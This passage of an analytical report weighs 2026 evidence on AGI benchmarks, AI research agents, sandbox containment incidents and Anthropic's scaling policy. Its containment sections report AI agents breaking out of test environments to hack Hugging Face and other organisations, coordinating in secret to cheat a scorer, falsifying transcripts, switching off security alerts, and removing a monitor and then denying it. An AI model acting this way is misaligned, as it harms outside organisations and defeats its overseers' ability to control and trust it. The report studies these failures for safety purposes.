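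TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

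People keep their train of thought between moves in these games, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which people set the baseline. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. Astra can evidently work out unfamiliar games, but it seems to be worse at deciding in advance what it will need to remember.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games the models solved. Astra's result is the best evidence so far that a current model can learn something new from little experience, but it covers only part of Chollet's measure, which also counts what a system knew beforehand. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra was trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the earlier,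 static versions of the test became easier to overfit as developers added training data aimed at them.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability, because they have fixed rules and definite goals and always respond to a move in the same way. ARC Prize said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it declined to call Astra AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a much narrower claim than Brockman's announcement of an AGI era. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

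### Tasks that take a person hours

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then has the model attempt each task six times. A curve fitted to the results estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

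The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where trying again would have helped.

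In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails, and the best models were failing few. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

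Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a new assessment METR published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

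METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low, so a measured ten hours might be anything from about 4 to 23. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

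However, equal increases in task length do not bring equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, their recent gains are, if anything, more impressive than the early ones.

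METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares a model to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do freelance jobs from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

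When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects acceptably, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (about 38 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the improvement to July 2026 and puts the best rate at 16.1%. Part of the rise comes from the harness, which paired the newer models with a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

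Results on the Remote Labor Index cast doubt on time horizons as a general measure of AI ability. Coding tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but success on the index did not fall as human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast that AI will do month-long jobs once its time horizon reaches a month may therefore be wrong for much work outside software.

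Testing this kind of work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have come from was crude and misshapen. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and today's agents are still weak at using such programs.

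A perfect score would still leave much of what employees do untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect systems that improve on tests like this to become more useful in practice too, but note that each task is well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, a freelancer who gets a written brief does not take part in the meetings where the client works out what to ask for.

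These results predate Astra, but they are relevant to whether it is AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at paid work. Even if Astra did three times as well as Fable 5, it would still fall short of the professional on more than half of these projects.

### Doing AI research

AI research is a useful test of generality because it combines programming, which models do well, with choosing questions and recognising a dead end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference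 submission.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed servers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

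The two agents began with ideas much like the paper's, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them after the first failures. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Over 15 rounds of self-review, a separate AI reviewer never accepted any of the agents' drafts, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, by contrast, agents often didn't know they had gone wrong. A programmer can learn from an error message that a line is broken, but a researcher who receives a critical review still has to decide whether to fix the paper or abandon it.

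Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original harness probably did not cause them. They have not yet tested Astra.

OpenAI's figures on its own research show rapid progress, but less capability than METR's tests suggest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

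An agent that succeeds at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of about three hours at most, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older test becomes unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

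The growth looks faster at lower success rates. In October, success fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it fell as much again at the next doubling, agents would complete 24% of tasks of 8 to 16 hours, about what they managed in March on tasks a quarter as long. A fourfold increase in task length in seven months would match METR's trend. This rough extrapolation suggests that agents have improved more at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

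METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

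Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out serious limitations of METR's estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind, someone who does only half her work 12 times as fast finishes all of it about 1.8 times as fast.

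Anthropic's findings are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, who point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If companies can progress mostly by improving well-defined scores, agents with poor judgement could keep speeding up development for some time. If progress depends on new ideas, the speedup should fade once the easily measured improvements run out.

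### An uneven profile

Scoring abilities separately shows gaps that a single score hides. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. But it got 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, only 4 for visual processing, and zero for long-term memory storage. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a newer model would do better at reasoning.

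R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes similar contrasts across many tests. In 2025 the best model answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. On questions that require working through scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs. When testers asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, 42 recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

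Developers can fix many such failures one at a time, and the clock and car-wash results may already be out of date. The failures still matter because nobody would have predicted them from the science scores. A person who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly read a clock, so an employer doesn't need to check, but each of a model's abilities is in doubt until someone tests it.

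Uneven abilities can still improve together. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's results on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in small groups of tasks, and most of the progress was gradual and broad. This supports the view that one training method produces general improvement, and it makes a sudden leap to AGI somewhat less likely. However, the study included only tasks that a language model could at least attempt, which leaves out the work where a missing ability would be most obvious.

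### What experts expected

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, not timing, so a researcher who expected AGI within five years after one more breakthrough would have given the same answer as one who never expected it. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" included the training behind "thinking" models, which was still new at the time.

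Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would pass particular tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 2.3%. A version of Google's Gemini reached that standard in July 2025.

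People closer to the work were also surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions before their experiment. Of the 11 who answered one question, nine expected the agents to hit technical errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. But ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the median estimate of the chance that a paper would be good enough to accept was only 30%.

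In these cases, experts underestimated AI mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and their pessimism was more accurate on tasks that require judgement. There are too few cases to be sure of this pattern, but it still makes a sceptic's failed prediction about a mathematics contest a poor reason to dismiss her doubts about whether AI can do research.

### How the case for a wide gap stands

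Agents now finish some tasks that take people a full working day, which greatly weakens the argument that errors must accumulate until long tasks become impossible. The claim that current methods always need far more practice than a person to learn something new is also much weaker than it was.

The objections about judgement and memory have more support. Agents still handle open-ended research badly even when a reviewer points out what is wrong, and Astra lost more than a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score when it had to choose its own notes. These results leave LeCun's claim about physical understanding largely untested, because the ARC games are abstract and most of the other tests consist of work on a computer.

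Sceptics can also point out that scores on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.50%. The harness was part of the reason, but a general system should not need six months and a new model to cope with an unfamiliar kind of game. A high score on the day a new test appears would therefore be much stronger evidence of generality than a perfect score after developers have had time to prepare. Sceptics should also reconsider if agents answer the central questions of a dozen unpublished papers well enough for their authors to accept the results.

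The case for expecting AGI soon would be weaker if AI systems again scored near zero at first on the next version of ARC, or if their coding improved rapidly for another year and they had still not designed an evaluation that METR's staff could use. A slowdown at Anthropic would also weaken it, provided the company was still giving its agents more of the research to do.

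## Evidence on whether isolation holds

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. These cases are the best evidence so far of how containment works with capable models, because the developers had tried to isolate the models and failed. But the evidence covers only sandboxes that still had some connection to the outside, not air-gapped systems, because each model got out over a network.

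### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident began with a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and that OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI let the agents reach one internal service, which could itself connect to the internet, so that they could install software.

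From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws in the service to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to their test. They broke into it between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, counts four compromised services, including Hugging Face.

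Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got online, and OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day.

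Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have had access. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service. They closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents found a new way out the next day. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, which resembles the stovepiping that Pittman and colleagues warned about in 2018.

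### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

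The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

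Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to start looking for a way round the rules. A developer can reduce this pressure without strengthening containment, by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck.

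The number of agents matters too, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 20,000 agents worked independently and each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 86%. OpenAI's agents could also share what they found, so hundreds could start from the best discovery so far rather than only from their own.

Both the boundary and observation failed here. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, mostly in easily noticed trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, three of Babcock and colleagues' six requirements went unmet at once: blocking unintended routes, protecting records and keeping simultaneous tests apart.

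The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the review did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether OpenAI's repairs would be effective. On those questions, outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

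OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. A fairer trial would use an incident the monitors' designers had never seen.

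### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, in one case as early as April. One of them made an unauthorised attempt to get at money, and it also placed malicious code in a repository from which programmers download software. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests and reports that the malicious code ran on 15 systems.

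The earliest of these breaches went unnoticed for roughly three months, and it is unclear how long it would have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not had its own incident. Other developers may have reported no breaches because they contained their models well or because they did not look for any.

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked an outside system. An independent testing contractor had misconfigured the environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Rep. Lieu. Reports of misbehaving AI have also involved Google, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

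Outside testing gives people other than the developer a chance to find faults, but it also puts the model in a container the developer did not build. If several developers use the same testing firm, one mistake in its standard setup could release all their models. A developer that keeps its own tests behind an air gap therefore needs to require the same of its contractors, or have them test inside its own air gap.

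The published cases are probably only part of the total. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that since July OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A notification doesn't necessarily mean a successful break-in, so this figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's three.

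### A training run in September

On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its systems, another model got outside its isolated environment. The research model, which was still in training, was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was supposed to use a search tool that OpenAI provided, without reaching the live internet. The tool returned nothing useful, but a misconfiguration let the model get limited outside access, and it put its questions to a public chatbot.

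This incident did far less harm than the July one, and OpenAI noticed it much sooner. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer took it up three minutes later. But the system that should have stopped the run automatically failed, and the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's alignment team investigated and published its findings five days later, and the company decided not to resume training that model.

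Software can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, the agents had needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task in the test. OpenAI's newer 35-second stop control helps only if someone promptly gives the order.

Monitoring can fail as well. In early October, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team while doing ordinary programming work inside the company, and another removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. An air gap would not have prevented either case, since neither agent needed internet access to do it.

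### Why these cases don't test air gaps

In an older post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible forms of network isolation. Even so, the systems in the 2026 cases were clearly not air-gapped. OpenAI's July sandboxes could reach an internal service that was connected to the internet. In the Anthropic, Meta and September cases, a misconfiguration left the model a route to the live internet.

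Some security professionals concluded that developers should now use real air gaps. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for flaws that let them move from one layer to the next. The cases partly support him, since a physical gap would have blocked the routes the models took. But no developer in these cases had tried one, so the cases do not show that it would have contained a model.

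The evidence has to come from other industries, and it is mixed. Operators of critical infrastructure have long separated control systems from other networks, and OpenAI describes this kind of separation as a powerful control. But a determined attacker can get past it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

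The public record is too incomplete to calculate how often air gaps fail. Failures that wreck machinery become famous, but a gap that has held for thirty years attracts no attention, and spies who cross one undetected keep it secret.

The industrial cases also differ from AI containment, in some ways that make AI easier to contain and others that make it harder. In the industrial cases, the attackers were outside trying to get in, and they could recruit staff, buy equipment to practise on and wait for months. A contained model is in a weaker position because it starts on the inside and may have nobody outside to help it. But a power station may run the same control software for years, whereas an AI developer constantly has to bring in new data and code and take results out, and a mistake could happen in any of these transfers. The model may also be able to influence the people who carry them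 out, which a centrifuge controller cannot do.

A run of successful tests behind a real air gap would be limited evidence that isolation holds. If each model had a 3% chance of getting out, a company that tested 100 models would still see no escapes about one time in 20. A 3% chance is far too high for an accident that might be disastrous, and the company could never run enough ordinary tests to rule out such an accident. It would learn more by attacking its own air gap with capable models and expert staff, and by asking outsiders to judge the results.

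### Training without the live web

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it now trains all its frontier models without live internet access. It has replaced the web with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. Agents still get browsers, computer-use tools and programming environments, and can practise searching and using applications without touching a real website. They may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. According to Engadget, OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet.

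OpenAI's claim that it can train models on stored pages is useful evidence about how much isolation hinders developers. Many of its models are meant to browse the web for customers, and offline training should be hardest for such models. If it works for them, other developers will find it difficult to argue that live access is essential. But stored pages can't reproduce everything, and a model trained only on them may behave differently when a real shop runs out of stock or a real person answers an email. OpenAI has not yet published a comparison of models trained both ways. Its claim also leaves room for some tests that need the live internet, and a failure would matter most during those tests.

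The new arrangement is still not an air gap. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. According to Business Standard, these connections are for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI's testing of its research systems still found weaknesses, including in almost every service that kept such a connection. OpenAI has made fixes and now requires this kind of testing before it decides whether frontier training can go ahead.

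OpenAI has also set a stricter standard for the boundary. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the limits on what an agent can reach must hold even when the agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. It is right to assume such attempts, since the July agents made them, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the new system meets the standard. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its public products, but Diario TI notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

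Isolation is hard to maintain partly because a research cluster keeps changing. An OpenAI security engineer, quoted anonymously in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models work. Two changes that are harmless separately may together open a hole in a boundary that was sound a few days earlier. This is an argument for continuous automatic checks and for an air gap, because a mistake inside a disconnected cluster opens a route only to other parts of the cluster.

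Clubic reports that Anthropic also cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Two leading developers therefore accept that frontier models should do most of their early work offline. The scientists who signed the October open letter go further and ask for air gaps by default.

### Bad engineering or a warning

Yann LeCun regards the incidents as failures of ordinary engineering. He told *Fortune* that they were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He thinks the agents did what their developers had asked and "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", as Constantin reports.

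Much of the evidence supports him. These failures did not require a superintelligence. Misconfigurations caused the Anthropic, Meta and September incidents, and a careful engineer can find a misconfiguration before a model does. In July OpenAI gave many agents the same login credentials for the shared service, left its best monitoring off, and restarted the tests two days after finding that someone or something had taken control of that service.

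His account of the agents is less convincing. OpenAI had asked them to solve test problems in a sandbox, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, though a few refused. They weren't necessarily malicious. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent his company had caught "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. But a program that knowingly exceeds its instructions to reach a goal poses a different engineering problem from one that follows them.

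The October letter's signatories blame both poor security practice and the models' behaviour, while others emphasise the models' capabilities. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's model had "outsmarted its creators". The Center for AI Safety expects more escapes because AI is improving much faster than computer security and making containment robust will probably take years. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", though it has some reason to prefer that description to "horribly designed".

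These readings are partly compatible, since a sandbox can fail both because it was poorly built and because the model was skilled. They differ mainly in what they predict. If LeCun is right, competent engineers should be able to contain this generation of models, and probably the next, in a well-built sandbox. If the Center for AI Safety is right, even well-run sandboxes will keep failing as models improve, until developers slow down or security catches up.

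Researchers could test this by rebuilding the July environment, with its original flaws, inside an air-gapped cluster and running models of different ages in it. If models from 2024 also escaped, the sandbox was bad, but if only the newest did, the design had been good enough for earlier models. The researchers could then fix the obvious mistakes, such as the shared credentials, and see whether the newest models still escaped by finding unknown flaws. If they did, that would be strong evidence against the view that ordinary competence is enough.

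A second experiment would vary the models' instructions instead of their isolation. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get. This suggests that much of the behaviour depends on how developers set models up. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers in July, up to seven would have remained, and a single agent can be enough to open a route. Developers therefore need to know how rare the behaviour becomes and whether the remaining attackers can still recruit others.

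Over a longer period, the most informative evidence would be a complete record of failures and near misses, including the number of test runs and the strength of each container. Today the public hears about some escapes and almost nothing about the attempts that a sandbox stopped. If two companies each report three escapes, but one ran a thousand tests and the other a million, the second has a rate a thousand times lower. The record should also separate misconfigurations from previously unknown flaws. Fewer misconfigurations over time would show that companies were getting better at setting up containers. If escapes through unknown flaws rose at the same time, in environments that outside experts had judged well built, the problem would lie in the models' growing ability, and more careful configuration would not solve it.

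## Evidence on whether companies keep costly safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop training models that it could not make safe. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their training because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The theory of racing predicts the withdrawal, but the pauses in training look like the kind of costly restraint that a race is supposed to prevent.

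### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. The second list now includes protection against hackers working for the strongest states. To contain models that might sabotage their developers, Anthropic recommends that companies restrict and monitor what the models do internally and make a strong case that serious sabotage won't happen. It promises to describe its own models and monitoring in public reports, and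 it expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, but these depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists three:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
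- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. An early AGI might well fall short of this when its developers first test it, in which case neither promise to delay would apply to those tests.

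The condition about a lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But companies keep their unreleased models secret. If Anthropic can't tell how close a rival is, it has neither "clear evidence" of a lead nor "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful, so it is free to continue. It adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

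### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its February announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company may be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. In a shorter explanation to *Business Insider*, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

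In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

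The wording of the older versions supports him. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, conclude that the pledge was always conditional. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are strict or far behind.

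Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. Under the old one, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic into an expensive pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare this. Anthropic can now admit that a risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. But Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report justifying its decision to continue won't have the same effect.

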